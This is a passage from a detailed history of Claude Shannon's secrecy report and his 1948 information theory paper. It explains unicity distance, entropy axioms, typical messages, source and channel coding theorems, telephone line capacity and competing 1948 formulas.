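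Even with compression, the sender and receiver must exchange, by a separate route, a secret key with as many bits as the information they plan to send. Shannon thought this worth the trouble for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where there are few possible messages. He also suggested an easier method for spies and diplomats, who could make a key from ordinary books. Codebreakers can usually solve a cipher whose key is a single passage of English, because English is too predictable, but he calculated that adding about four different texts together would be safe.

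The theorem covers only what the enemy can work out from the cryptogram. In 1943, according to a declassified National Security Agency history, a Bell researcher noticed spikes on an oscilloscope across the laboratory each time a one-time-tape cipher machine advanced. Engineers in a building 80 feet away then recovered about three-quarters of the text the machine was enciphering. Writers on AI alignment have used such leaks to show how a sound proof can rest on an incomplete model of the enemy.

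### Unicity distance

Most ciphers use a short key for many messages, so they can't have perfect secrecy. The practical question is how much text the enemy needs before only one solution makes sense. Shannon called this amount the *unicity distance*.

The message and the key together determine the cryptogram, and the cryptogram and the key together determine the message. The two pairs therefore have the same entropy. Since the sender chooses the key independently of the message,

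H(M) + H(K) = H(E) + H(K|E)

Now consider a cryptogram of N letters. Its entropy H(E) is at most N × log₂ 26, or 4.70N bits. The message has less, because English is partly predictable. Write D for the redundancy per letter, which is the gap between 4.70 bits and the entropy per letter of English. Then H(M) is about (4.70 − D)N, and

H(K|E) ≥ H(K) − DN

Each intercepted letter can reduce the enemy's uncertainty about the key by at most D bits on average, where D is the redundancy per letter of the message's language. If the enemy's initial uncertainty about the key is H(K) bits, some uncertainty must remain until the enemy has intercepted H(K)/D letters.

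This gives a minimum, and a particular cipher might hold out longer. To estimate how ordinary ciphers behave, Shannon imagined one in which each wrong key turns the cryptogram into a random string of letters. The chance that such a string looks like English is about 1 in 2 to the power DN. Once the number of keys is small compared with this, the false solutions disappear. The uncertainty follows the minimum down almost to zero, so the unicity distance is roughly

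N = H(K)/D

For simple substitution, log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits. Shannon took the redundancy of English to be about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or 2.35 bits, based on patterns up to about eight letters long. The formula then gives 88.4/2.35 = 38 letters. (With 3.2 bits, closer to later estimates, it gives 28.)

Shannon's summary gives a figure of about 30, which he reached by taking the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be about 20 and dividing by 0.7. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who prepared the report for publication, points out in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015) that the logarithm is about 27. Shannon repeated the error in 1949, although elsewhere in the 1945 report he had correctly written that the key would fit on 88 two-position switches.

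The figure of 30 is nevertheless closer to the truth than 38, because the wrong logarithm roughly cancelled a missing correction for the part of the key that a short message doesn't use. If 27 letters of English contain 14 different ones, only 14 of the 26 substitutions affect the cryptogram, and the enemy doesn't need the rest to read it. Choosing those 14 takes log₂(26 × 25 × … × 13) = 59.5 bits, and 59.5/2.35 is about 25. In the body of the report, Shannon corrected for this and for the lower redundancy at the start of a text, and obtained 27 letters. He then compared this with actual cryptograms, and found that with 30 letters there was nearly always one solution, while with 22 it was usually easy to find several.

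The result gave codebreakers a way to test dubious solutions, such as the hidden messages by Francis Bacon that people had long claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays. Shannon wrote that a solution is trustworthy if the claimed system and key make sense of a text much longer than the unicity distance. If the text is about as long as that or shorter, there are probably other solutions just as good.

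It also showed that redundancy makes ciphers breakable. If English had none, every key would turn the cryptogram into an acceptable message, and no amount of intercepted text would reveal which was right. A sender can therefore make a cipher harder to break by removing redundancy before enciphering. Shannon suggested leaving out vowels wherever the receiver could restore them, which he thought would make the unicity distance three or four times longer. Perfect compression would do better, but the machine performing it would need to store more than a dictionary, and one wrong letter in transmission could garble a whole stretch of the message.

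A cipher's unique solution may still be very hard to find. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the key to a simple substitution cipher. People solve such ciphers by hand because they can test parts of the key separately. If each guess rules out half the remaining keys, 88 or 89 guesses are enough. Shannon therefore treated the work of breaking a cipher separately from whether its solution is unique. He had no theorem about this work like his theorems on secrecy, and he observed that many ciphers had withstood every known attack until a new one broke them. As one remedy, he proposed designing a cipher so that breaking it requires solving another problem already known to be laborious.

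### Which theory came first

Shannon published the secrecy paper a year after the 1948 paper and presented it as an application of the earlier work. Diffie argues that Shannon actually developed information theory to support his cryptography. The 1945 report already contains much of the later theory. It defines H = −Σ p log p on its first page of mathematics, models English as a random process, and states how far a text can be compressed. Golomb (2002) similarly suggests that thinking about the set of all possible keys may have led Shannon to the 1948 theory.

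The report also contains evidence against this. In a footnote, Shannon promised to develop the results on entropy in a forthcoming memorandum on the transmission of information. Later in the report, to show that his compressed one-time pad uses as little key as possible, he appealed to the methods of "the 'Information' paper". He must have done at least part of that work by September 1945. Diffie has established which document was finished first, but this doesn't settle where the ideas came from.

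Shannon's recollections suggest that he started with communication. He dated his probabilistic model to 1940, and Price remarked in the interview that Shannon was not yet working on cryptography then. Shannon was recalling this 42 years later, but the letter to Bush independently shows that he was working on the general communication problem in 1939. However, he also told the historian David Kahn that the two subjects were so close together during the war that "you couldn't separate them". Most likely, the question came from communication and Shannon worked out much of the mathematics while working on both problems at once.

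General histories, including Wikipedia's, often date the substantial completion of the work for the 1948 paper to the end of 1944. The 1945 report only partly fits this. Its reference to the "Information" paper suggests that some of the proofs existed, but its footnote describes a coherent treatment as still to be written. The report's two parts on the theory of secrecy contain no theorem about noisy channels, so they can't show whether Shannon had already found that theorem, the more surprising of his two main results.

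## Shannon's 1948 paper: setting meaning aside and measuring a source

The theory Shannon had promised in 1945 appeared in two parts in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, in July and October 1948. Shannon described the basic problem as reproducing at one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. He granted that messages often have meaning, but called that meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer treats the message as one of a set of possible messages and must design a system that works for all of them. Shannon had reasoned about ciphers in the same way, by counting the keys the sender might have used.

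### What the exclusion of meaning buys

Leaving out meaning lets engineers test a system without understanding the messages, by comparing what went in with what came out. A telegraph company can do this even for an enciphered order that its clerks can't read. The paper was published as a book in 1949, with an introduction by the mathematician Warren Weaver. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, he points out that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be equivalent in terms of information.

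The philosopher of physics Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, suggests that Shannon understated his case for setting meaning aside. Much of what travels over a line has no meaning of its own. During a telephone call, the line carries a record of sound waves, often as a string of digits, and the equipment treats a cough the same way as a word.

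Meaning still has an indirect effect, because people mostly write sensible sentences, which makes some sequences of letters much more common than others. A good code takes advantage of this. Shannon kept these frequencies, which Hartley had excluded along with psychological considerations, but ignored the reasons for them.

Excluding meaning also has a drawback: a telegram that arrives with "meet me at 5" changed to "meet me at 6" has one wrong symbol, the same as a telegram with a misspelt greeting. For speech, which no system reproduces perfectly, Shannon let the designer choose a measure of how bad each error is, such as the share of words that a listener misinterprets. A designer could penalise some errors more than others, but the theory would not supply the penalties. Weaver also warned that the engineering might still have a bearing on meaning, and philosophers soon tried to measure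 the meaning of messages.

### Information as a property of the source

Under this approach, nobody can work out how much information a telegram contains without knowing what else the sender might have sent, and how often. Timpson stresses that information in Shannon's theory describes the source and not the individual message. The formula log₂(1/p) does give a number for a single outcome, but that number depends on the source. The same word, "heads", carries 3.18 bits if it comes from the coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time and 1 bit if it comes from a fair coin.

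A source that can produce only one message has an entropy of zero. Shannon's example is a machine that calculates the digits of π. No channel is needed to send the digits, because a second machine at the other end could calculate them. If that is impractical, the designer can ignore the rule behind the digits and build a system that could send any sequence of digits, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per digit. The entropy therefore also depends on how much of the source's statistics the designer decides to use.

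The same applies to sources with memory. Shannon modelled a source as a system with a finite number of states, where each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol. The entropy of the source is the average of the entropies of the states, weighted by how often the source is in each. In one of his artificial languages there are three letters, and each letter affects only the next one:

| Last letter | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Entropy of next letter | Share of the time |
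|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 9/27 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 bits | 16/27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.36 bits | 2/27 |

The weighted average is 0.93 bits per letter. A designer who knew only how common each letter is would calculate 1.25 bits, and one who knew only that there are three letters would calculate log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

### Three conditions that lead to the formula

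The paper contains an argument for the entropy formula that doesn't mention codes. Shannon asked for a measure H of how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities, and proposed three conditions:

1. *Continuity*: a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
2. *Growth*: if all outcomes are equally likely, H increases with the number of outcomes.
3. *Grouping*: if we split a choice into two successive choices, the original H is the weighted sum of the H of each part.

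Of Shannon's conditions, grouping restricts the measure of uncertainty the most. Suppose an urn contains three red balls, two white balls and one blue ball, and someone draws one. We can find out which ball it was in one step, or first learn its colour and then which ball of that colour it was. The grouping condition requires the uncertainty about the ball to equal the uncertainty about its colour plus the average uncertainty that remains once we know the colour.

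The derivation starts with equally likely outcomes. Write A(n) for the uncertainty when there are n of them. Choosing one of eight things is the same as making three successive choices between two, so A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s). Most numbers aren't exact powers of each other, and Shannon dealt with these by trapping them between powers. Take 10 and 2. Because 10 lies between 2³ and 2⁴, the growth condition puts A(10) between 3 and 4 times A(2). Ten successive choices among ten things have 10¹⁰ possible results, which lies between 2³³ and 2³⁴, so A(10) is between 3.3 and 3.4 times A(2). A hundred choices narrow this to between 3.32 and 3.33. The only number that stays inside every such pair of limits is log₂ 10, or 3.3219…, and the same argument works for any two numbers. Therefore

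A(n) = K log n

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit.

The urn then shows how to handle unequal probabilities. Its six balls are equally likely to be drawn, so the uncertainty about which ball is drawn is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. Learning the colour leaves three possibilities if the ball is red (probability ½), two if it is white (⅓) and one if it is blue (⅙). The average remaining uncertainty is therefore ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2 = 1.126 bits. By the grouping condition, the uncertainty about the colour must be the difference, 1.459 bits, which equals −Σ p log₂ p for these three probabilities. An urn with enough balls can represent any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity extends the formula to all the others.

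Shannon wrote that the derivation and its assumptions are "in no way necessary for the present theory", and that he included them to make his definitions more plausible. He said the real justification for the definitions would lie in their implications. Timpson (2002) observes in *On a Supposed Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shannon Information in Quantum Mechanics* that some later writers, notably the physicist E. T. Jaynes, gave the derivation more weight.

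Shannon's caution looks wise, because people can reasonably reject the grouping condition. Timpson notes that Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics, argued in 1990 that it isn't a natural requirement for a measure of information. The condition requires averaging the remaining uncertainty, which can hide large increases in particular cases. In an example of Uffink's that Timpson repeats, someone is fairly sure that their keys are in their pocket, but if not, the keys could equally be in any of a hundred other places. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the keys are in the pocket, the entropy is 1.13 bits. When the owner finds the pocket empty, the entropy rises to log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the owner knows more than before but is also more uncertain. The grouping formula multiplies these 6.64 bits by a tenth, the probability that the pocket is empty. Shannon's statement that knowing one thing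 never increases the uncertainty about another is true only on average.

### Typical messages

The implications that Shannon had in mind begin with the behaviour of long messages. Suppose a source picks each symbol independently. In a message of N symbols, a symbol with probability p will turn up about pN times, and this becomes more reliable as N grows. Almost every long message therefore contains the symbols in nearly the same proportions. Messages with the same proportions have the same probability, and for the expected proportions this probability is

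2^(−NH)

where H is the entropy per symbol.

In 1,000 flips of the 11 per cent coin, the expected number of heads is 110. Any particular record with 110 heads and 890 tails has a probability of 0.11¹¹⁰ × 0.89⁸⁹⁰, or about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there can be at most about 2⁵⁰⁰ such records. The coin could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different records, so these make up at most about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the total.

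Shannon's precise statement is that, for any two small positive numbers ε and δ, the messages of length N fall into two groups if N is large enough. One group has a total probability of less than ε. Every message in the other group has a probability p for which (1/N) log₂(1/p) is within δ of H. Mathematicians now call the messages in this second group *typical*. There are at most 2^(N(H+δ)) of them, because each has a probability of at least 2^(−N(H+δ)).

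The most probable message is usually not typical. A record of 1,000 tails has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁶⁸, far higher than any single record with 110 heads. But there is only one such record, and someone who flips this coin 1,000 times will almost certainly not see it.

The result also holds for sources with memory if they are *ergodic*, which roughly means that every long message has the same statistics. Shannon's example of a non-ergodic source selects one of two processes at the start and uses it forever. Each long message then has the statistics of only one process, so messages from the two processes can have different entropies. Shannon proved the result for ergodic sources with a finite number of states, and mathematicians later extended it to more general ones.

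### The source coding theorem

To build a code from the typical messages, the designer numbers them all and sends the number of the one that occurs, which takes about N(H+δ) binary digits. The remaining messages get longer codewords, and an extra digit at the front of each codeword marks which kind it is. The longer codewords hardly affect the average length because they are so rarely used. By making N large, the designer can bring the average as close as they like to H digits per symbol.

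With fewer digits the scheme fails, because there aren't enough numbers for the records. The table shows the results for 1,000 flips of the 11 per cent coin if every number has the same length and the designer numbers the most probable records first.

| Binary digits available | Share of records with a number |
|---|---|
| 400 | about 0.1% |
| 450 | about 7% |
| 500 | about 58% |
| 550 | about 97% |
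| 600 | about 99.99% |

The change becomes sharper as messages get longer. For a million flips, the share rises from about 0.1 per cent at 0.497 digits per flip to more than 99.9 per cent at 0.503. Shannon proved that the number of digits needed per symbol approaches H as message length increases without bound, whether the designer wants to cover 1 per cent of what the source produces or 99 per cent.

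Using codewords of different lengths can't get below this limit either. If the receiver can recover every message, encoding doesn't change the entropy, so the digits that encode N symbols still have an entropy of NH bits. Each binary digit has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so a long stream of messages needs at least H digits per symbol on average.

Shannon stated the theorem for a channel without noise. If the source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and the channel can carry C bits per second, a suitable code can transmit at any average rate below C/H symbols per second, and no code can exceed C/H.

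### A source with four letters

Shannon gave a second proof, which constructs a code. The designer lists the messages from most to least probable and, for each one, adds up the probabilities of all the messages above it. The message's codeword is the first m digits after the point when this total is written in binary, where p is the message's probability and m is log₂(1/p) rounded up to a whole number. Every later total is larger by at least p, which is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so no later codeword can begin with the same m digits.

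His example is a source that picks the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

| Letter | Probability | Total above it | In binary | Digits kept | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.000 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.100 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.110 | 3 | 110 |
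| D | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.111 | 3 | 111 |

The message AABACABD becomes 00100110010111, which has 14 digits. With two digits for every letter, it would have 16. Codewords average 1.75 digits, which is exactly the entropy of the source, so no code can have a shorter average. A line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second can send 571 letters a second from this source with Shannon's code, and 500 with the two-digit code. The encoded stream contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s on average and has no pattern that a further code could use to shorten it.

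The codewords are the same as those for pairs of flips of the 11 per cent coin, where they averaged 0.66 digits per flip and the entropy was 0.50. But here every probability is a power of one half, so log₂(1/p) is a whole number and the designer never has to round. For other sources, rounding up adds less than one digit per codeword. If a codeword covers 100 independent symbols, this is less than a hundredth of a digit per symbol. Longer blocks increase the delay, however, since the transmitter has to wait for all 100 symbols before it can choose the codeword. Robert Fano, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, independently found almost the same code by repeatedly dividing the list of messages into two parts of nearly equal probability.

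The code suits this source but may be inefficient for another. If the four letters were equally likely, it would average 2.25 digits per letter, more than the two needed by a code that gives every letter two digits. Even with the original source, the message DDDD takes 12 digits instead of the 8 it would take in the two-digit code. The system works for every possible selection, as Shannon required, but it can't shorten them all.

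### Why the theorem settles more than the conditions

The source coding theorem gives entropy what people now call an *operational justification*, a proof that a quantity answers a practical question that can be asked without referring to that quantity. Here the question is how few binary digits per letter are enough. A telegraph company could have asked this in 1900 without any opinion about how to measure uncertainty.

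The three conditions can only persuade someone who already finds them reasonable, and weaker conditions allow many other measures. In 1961 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi considered replacing the grouping condition with a much weaker one, that the entropies of two independent experiments should add up. He showed that an infinite family of measures passes this test:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ p^α

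Here α, the *order*, can be any positive number except 1. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon's entropy. As α approaches 0, every possible outcome counts equally, as in Hartley's measure. Higher orders give more weight to common outcomes.

| Order | Four-letter source | 11 per cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Hartley) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.87 | 0.70 |
| Near 1 (Shannon) | 1.75 | 0.50 |
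| 2 | 1.54 | 0.31 |

All of these measures are zero when one outcome is certain and reach their maximum when all outcomes are equally likely. Intuition about uncertainty doesn't show which is right, and anyone who rejects the grouping condition, as Uffink did, has no axiom left that picks out order 1. Timpson cites another observation of Uffink's that further weakens the argument from the axioms: apart from the source coding theorem, the most significant consequences Shannon drew from his formula also hold for a class of uncertainty measures.

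The theorem shows that the measure of order 1 is the limit on compression. If the measure of order 2 were the limit, 314 digits would be enough for 1,000 flips of the coin, but even with 400 digits, only about one record in a thousand gets a number. The measure of order 1/2 is too high. Relying on it would mean setting aside about 700 digits for the record and wasting some 200 of them.

The rival measures may still be useful. Mathematicians went on to propose many more, and *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (Aczél, 1984) surveys why some of them may be useful and others not. Campbell (1966), in *Definition of Entropy by Means of a Coding Problem*, complained that the axioms for both Shannon's and Rényi's entropies had "little apparent connection" with coding theorems. He therefore started from a coding problem and obtained Shannon's entropy or Rényi's, depending on his other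 assumptions.

The choice can depend on how heavily long codewords are penalised. The source coding theorem concerns the average number of digits, so a six-digit codeword counts as twice as bad as a three-digit one. Suppose instead that each extra digit doubles a codeword's penalty. To minimise the average penalty, the designer should give rare letters shorter codewords than Shannon's code does, and common letters longer ones. If we express the average penalty as the length of a codeword with that penalty, the lowest value that codes for long blocks can approach is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2. For the four-letter source, that is 1.87 digits per letter instead of 1.75.

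## Shannon's 1948 paper: the limit on a noisy channel

The source coding theorem assumes that the channel delivers every digit correctly. On a noisy line some digits arrive wrong, and the obvious remedy is to repeat them. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and reverses 1 per cent of them at random. If the sender sends each digit three times and the receiver goes by the majority, a digit comes out wrong only when noise reverses at least two of the three copies. The probability of this is

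3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03 per cent. The price is two-thirds of the speed, and more copies cost more.

| Copies of each digit | Message digits a second | Share wrong | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 333 | 0.03% | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 200 | 0.001% | 8.5 minutes |
| 7 | 143 | 0.00003% | 5.7 hours |

With this method, the sender can make errors as rare as they like only by letting the speed fall towards zero. Shannon wrote that one would expect the same of every method, but that this is "by no means true." If it were, a noisy line would have no definite capacity, only a different one for each error rate that its users could tolerate.

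### Capacity

Shannon used the same 1 per cent line to show how to measure what gets through. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the source produces 1,000 bits a second, and the equivocation is

0.99 log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 log₂(1/0.01) = 0.081 bits per digit

or 81 bits a second. This leaves 919 bits, not the 990 that subtracting the ten wrong digits a second would give. Each error costs about eight bits, most of which go on saying where it is.

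Capacity, the largest mutual information that any source can achieve between input X and output Y, is

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)]

Errors on the 1 per cent line are equally likely for 0 and 1, so its capacity of 919 bits a second is reached by sending both equally often. On other channels, the sender must use some symbols more often than others to reach capacity. One of Shannon's examples has three symbols. Noise never affects the first, but it sometimes turns the second into the third or the third into the second. If each of those two is changed 11 per cent of the time, a sender who uses all three symbols equally often gets 1.25 bits per symbol through. Using the first symbol 41 per cent of the time and the others 29 per cent each raises this to 1.27 bits, which is the capacity.

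### The theorem and its converse

Suppose a source produces H bits a second and a channel has a capacity of C bits a second. Shannon's theorem states that if H is below C, some code makes errors as rare as the designer wants. If H is above C, codes can bring the equivocation as close as desired to H − C, but never below it.

On the 1 per cent line, a sender can therefore transmit 900 bits a second with one error a day or one error a century. The lower error rate requires longer codewords and more delay, but does not reduce the speed.

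The limit, known as the *converse* of the theorem, follows almost directly from the definition of capacity. If a source producing C + a bits a second left an equivocation of less than a, the mutual information between the channel's input and output would be more than C, which is the largest value it can have. A sender who transmits 1,000 bits a second over the 1 per cent line must accept at least 81 bits a second of equivocation. Sending the digits uncoded achieves this minimum, so coding can't reduce the equivocation at that speed.

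This argument compares what enters the channel with what leaves it, whereas the users care about the message before encoding and after decoding. Shannon closed the gap with a result now known as the *data processing inequality*. If Y is the received signal and V is anything the receiver produces from it, then

I(X;V) ≤ I(X;Y)

No operation, even a random one, can increase the information a received signal carries about what was sent. If X is the sent signal, Y the received signal and V the result of the operation, then V depends on X only through Y, so Y and V together provide no more information about X than Y alone. V alone can't provide more than the two together, so it can't provide more than Y.

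When a fair coin flip is sent over the line with 11 per cent errors, the received copy carries 0.50 bits of information about the flip. If the receiver forwards that copy over a second such line, the final copy is wrong 19.6 per cent of the time and carries 0.29 bits. No processing of the final copy alone can recover the missing 0.21 bits. Someone could recover them by looking at the first copy again, but the inequality doesn't cover that case because the first copy is a second source of information about the flip.

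The inequality limits the amount of information but doesn't measure its usefulness. A decoder's output usually contains slightly less information than the signal but is much easier to read.

### A code chosen at random

Shannon proved that rates below capacity are possible by showing that good codes exist, without constructing any. For example, suppose the sender wants to transmit 400 bits in each block of 1,000 digits over the line with 11 per cent errors, which has a capacity of half a bit per digit.

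1. *Choosing the code.* There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible messages. For each one, someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times and writes down the result as its codeword. Sender and receiver both have a copy of this codebook.
2. *Transmission.* The sender looks up the message and sends its codeword. The line reverses about 110 of the 1,000 digits. It reverses more than 140 in only about one block in 700.
3. *Decoding.* The receiver searches the codebook for codewords that differ from the received block in at most 140 places. If there is exactly one, the receiver accepts it.
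4. *Counting false matches.* Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, about 2⁵⁸⁰ are within 140 places of the received block. The coin flips that produced the other codewords had nothing to do with this block, so each of those codewords has a chance of 2⁵⁸⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴²⁰ of falling in this range. There are about 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, so the chance that any of them does is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Decoding therefore fails about once in 700 blocks, nearly always because the noise was unusually heavy. Sending everything three times over the same line would deliver only 333 message digits per block, and about 11 of them would be wrong.

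If the blocks are ten times longer, the sender transmits 4,000 bits in 10,000 digits, with a limit of 1,400 differences. The rate is the same, but the share of errors varies much less from block to block, so decoding fails less than once in a billion billion blocks. Contrary to the expectation about speed, lengthening the blocks was enough to make transmission more reliable.

The general calculation shows why the dividing line is the capacity. Over a long time T, the source that achieves capacity has about 2^(T·H(X)) typical signals, with entropies measured per second. Each received signal could plausibly have come from about 2^(T·H(X|Y)) of them. If the sender picks 2^(TR) signals at random as codewords, the expected number of false matches is about

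2^(TR) × 2^(T·H(X|Y)) / 2^(T·H(X)) = 2^(−T(C − R))

If the transmission rate R is below the channel capacity C, the expected number of wrong messages that match the received signal under a randomly chosen code shrinks towards zero as the transmission time T grows. If R is above C, that number grows with T, and the receiver can't reliably identify the right message.

These failure rates are averages over every codebook that the coin flips could have produced. A particular codebook could be terrible, for instance if two messages got the same codeword. But the failure rates can't all be above their average, so at least one codebook must do at least as well as the average, which proves that a good code exists. Shannon also noted that nearly all the codebooks must be good. If the average failure rate is one in 10,000, at most one codebook in 100 can fail more often than one time in 100.

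Averaging over random codebooks also makes the failure rate manageable to calculate, because we only have to count strings. For one particular codebook, we would have to know how all its codewords lie relative to each other.

### What the argument does not supply

A codebook with 2⁴⁰⁰ entries has far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could write it down, let alone search it for every block. Shannon wrote that following the method of the proof was "generally impractical". Although almost every code would do, he knew of no explicit series of codes that approached the limit, apart from some trivial cases and certain limiting ones. He suspected that this was related to the difficulty of giving an explicit rule for producing a good approximation to a random sequence.

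Shannon gave one worked example of a code that perfectly matches a noisy channel, though he admitted that the example was somewhat unrealistic. The noise reverses at most one digit in every block of seven, and the eight possibilities (no error, or an error in any one of the seven positions) are equally likely. A code by his Bell colleague Richard Hamming, with four message digits and three check digits per block, corrects every error and reaches the channel's capacity of 4/7 of a bit per digit.

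Shannon's proof also used words like "about" and "small" where a mathematician would want explicit bounds. Others supplied those bounds over the following decade, but practical codes close to the limit took much longer to develop.

Although the theorem doesn't supply a usable code, it gives capacity an operational justification. Shannon restated the result by asking how many different signals of length T a sender can use if the receiver may misidentify them with a probability of at most q. The logarithm of that number, divided by T, approaches C as T grows. This holds for any q between 0 and 1, so the limit is the same whether the sender tolerates errors in half of the signals or in one in a million.

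### The capacity of a telephone line

Digits that flip with a fixed probability are a convenient model of a telegraph. On a telephone line the signal is a voltage that varies smoothly, and the noise adds to it. In the October instalment of the paper, Shannon found the capacity of such a line when the noise is thermal, the kind that Johnson had measured. This noise is spread evenly over the frequency band, and its voltages are *Gaussian*, meaning that they follow the bell curve. The result is

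C = W log₂(1 + P/N) bits a second

where W is the bandwidth in hertz, P is the average power of the signal and N is the average power of the noise. He derived it by subtracting the entropy of the noise from the largest entropy that the received signal could have.

*Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) derives the same formula geometrically, by treating a whole signal as a single point. A signal that lasts T seconds in a band of W hertz is fixed by 2WT samples, which can serve as the point's coordinates in a space of 2WT dimensions. For example, an hour of television in a band of 5 million hertz is one point in a space of 36 billion dimensions.

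In this space, the squared distance from the centre to a signal is the sum of its squared samples, which is 2WTP for a signal of power P. Noise moves the point by a predictable distance, because the squares of thousands of random samples add up to almost the same total every time. One second on a 3,000-hertz line gives 6,000 samples, and the distance is usually within 1 or 2 per cent of √(2WTN). The received signal will therefore lie close to the surface of a small sphere of this radius around the transmitted signal. The receiver can tell two signals apart if their spheres don't overlap.

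Received signals have a power of about P + N, so all the small spheres have to fit into a large one of radius √(2WT(P + N)). The volume of a sphere in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius. The number of small spheres that fit is therefore at most

(√((P + N)/N))^(2WT) = (1 + P/N)^(WT)

Taking the base-2 logarithm and dividing by T gives W log₂(1 + P/N).

Comparing volumes proves that no code can beat the limit, but not that any code can reach it, because signals might leave gaps between them, as oranges in a crate do. Random codes show that the limit can still be approached, since overlaps do no harm if they are rare enough. Shannon proposed recording many samples of random noise, using each one as the signal for a different message, and having the receiver pick the recording closest to what arrived. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Capacity of AWGN channels* (additive white Gaussian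 noise) splits the proof the same way, using random codes to show which rates are possible and geometry to show which aren't.

Consider a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 30 decibels above the noise, which means 1,000 times as much power. Its capacity is

C = 3,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 29,900 bits a second

or almost 5 bits for each of Nyquist's 6,000 pulses. Without noise, the same line had no limit at all.

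The formula also gives the amount of power a designer can save by using more bandwidth, which Armstrong and Reeves couldn't have calculated. If the bandwidth doubles, 1 + P/N can fall to its square root without loss of capacity. A 6,000-hertz line can therefore carry 29,900 bits a second with a signal only about 31 times as strong as the noise. Doubling the bandwidth can instead roughly square the ratio of signal to noise in the recovered sound, whereas doubling the swing in frequency modulation only multiplies that power ratio by four.

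Shannon's geometry explains why systems that use a wide band fail suddenly when noise increases. He pictured the possible messages as a line and the available signals as a square. To protect the messages from noise, the sender stretches the line by winding it back and forth until it fills the square. A small disturbance then moves the received point only a short way along the line. A disturbance larger than the gap between two neighbouring folds can move it to a distant part of the line, which represents a very different message.

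Shannon's bounds also imply that thermal noise is the worst case. Capacity is at least as high with any other noise of the same average power, provided the noise adds to the signal and is independent of it.

### Other formulas from 1948

Shannon acknowledged that several other people had developed similar formulas independently. Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon’s Formula and Hartley’s Rule*, compared them and found that most had counted voltage levels. If the receiver can't notice a change smaller than the noise voltage n, and the signal voltage is S, it can distinguish about 1 + S/n levels. With 2W pulses a second, this gives

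rate = 2W log₂(1 + S/n)

Five engineers published versions of this argument in 1948. Jacques Laplume, in France, published first, in April. Stanford Goldman followed in May and said that he had learned the equation from William Tuller. C. W. Earp published in June and said in a footnote that he had written the original version in October 1946. Tuller defended his thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also in June. André Clavier's extension of Hartley's law came last, in December. Earp, Tuller and Clavier all used root-mean-square voltages, a kind of average whose square is proportional to power.

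Lundheim (2002), in *On Shannon and “Shannon’s formula”*, remarks that most readers would consider Tuller's result equivalent to Shannon's. The two results are close when the signal is strong. On the telephone line at 30 decibels, the voltage ratio is 31.6 and Tuller's formula gives about 30,200 bits a second, 1 per cent above capacity. But when signal and noise are equally strong, it gives 6,000 bits a second, which no code can achieve because the capacity is only 3,000.

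Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closest to Shannon. In his book *Cybernetics* (1948) he took a Gaussian variable, added independent Gaussian noise, and calculated how much information the sum gives about the original. He got ½ log₂(1 + P/N) per sample, which at 2W samples a second is Shannon's formula. Like Shannon, he used probabilities and entropies. But as Rioul and Magossi point out, he didn't base his definition of information on any precise communication problem, so he didn't show what a sender can achieve.

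It is hard to tell how independent all this work was. Tuller wrote that he heard of Shannon's work in spring 1946, just after he finished the basis of his own, and learned the details only in summer 1948. Clavier and Shannon spoke at the same New York meeting in late 1947, and neither cited the other. According to I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology*, some of the rival results drew on Shannon's earlier work.

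Rioul and Magossi suggest that "Tuller–Shannon formula" would be a fair name. There is some case for sharing credit for the formula, which Lundheim treats as ready to be discovered because engineers by then understood bandwidth, noise and the logarithmic measure. But only Shannon proved the coding theorem, under which codes spread over many pulses can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate up to the limit. In Rioul and Magossi's account, the other engineers counted the levels a receiver could distinguish one pulse at a time, and Wiener calculated an amount of information.

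### Hartley's rule

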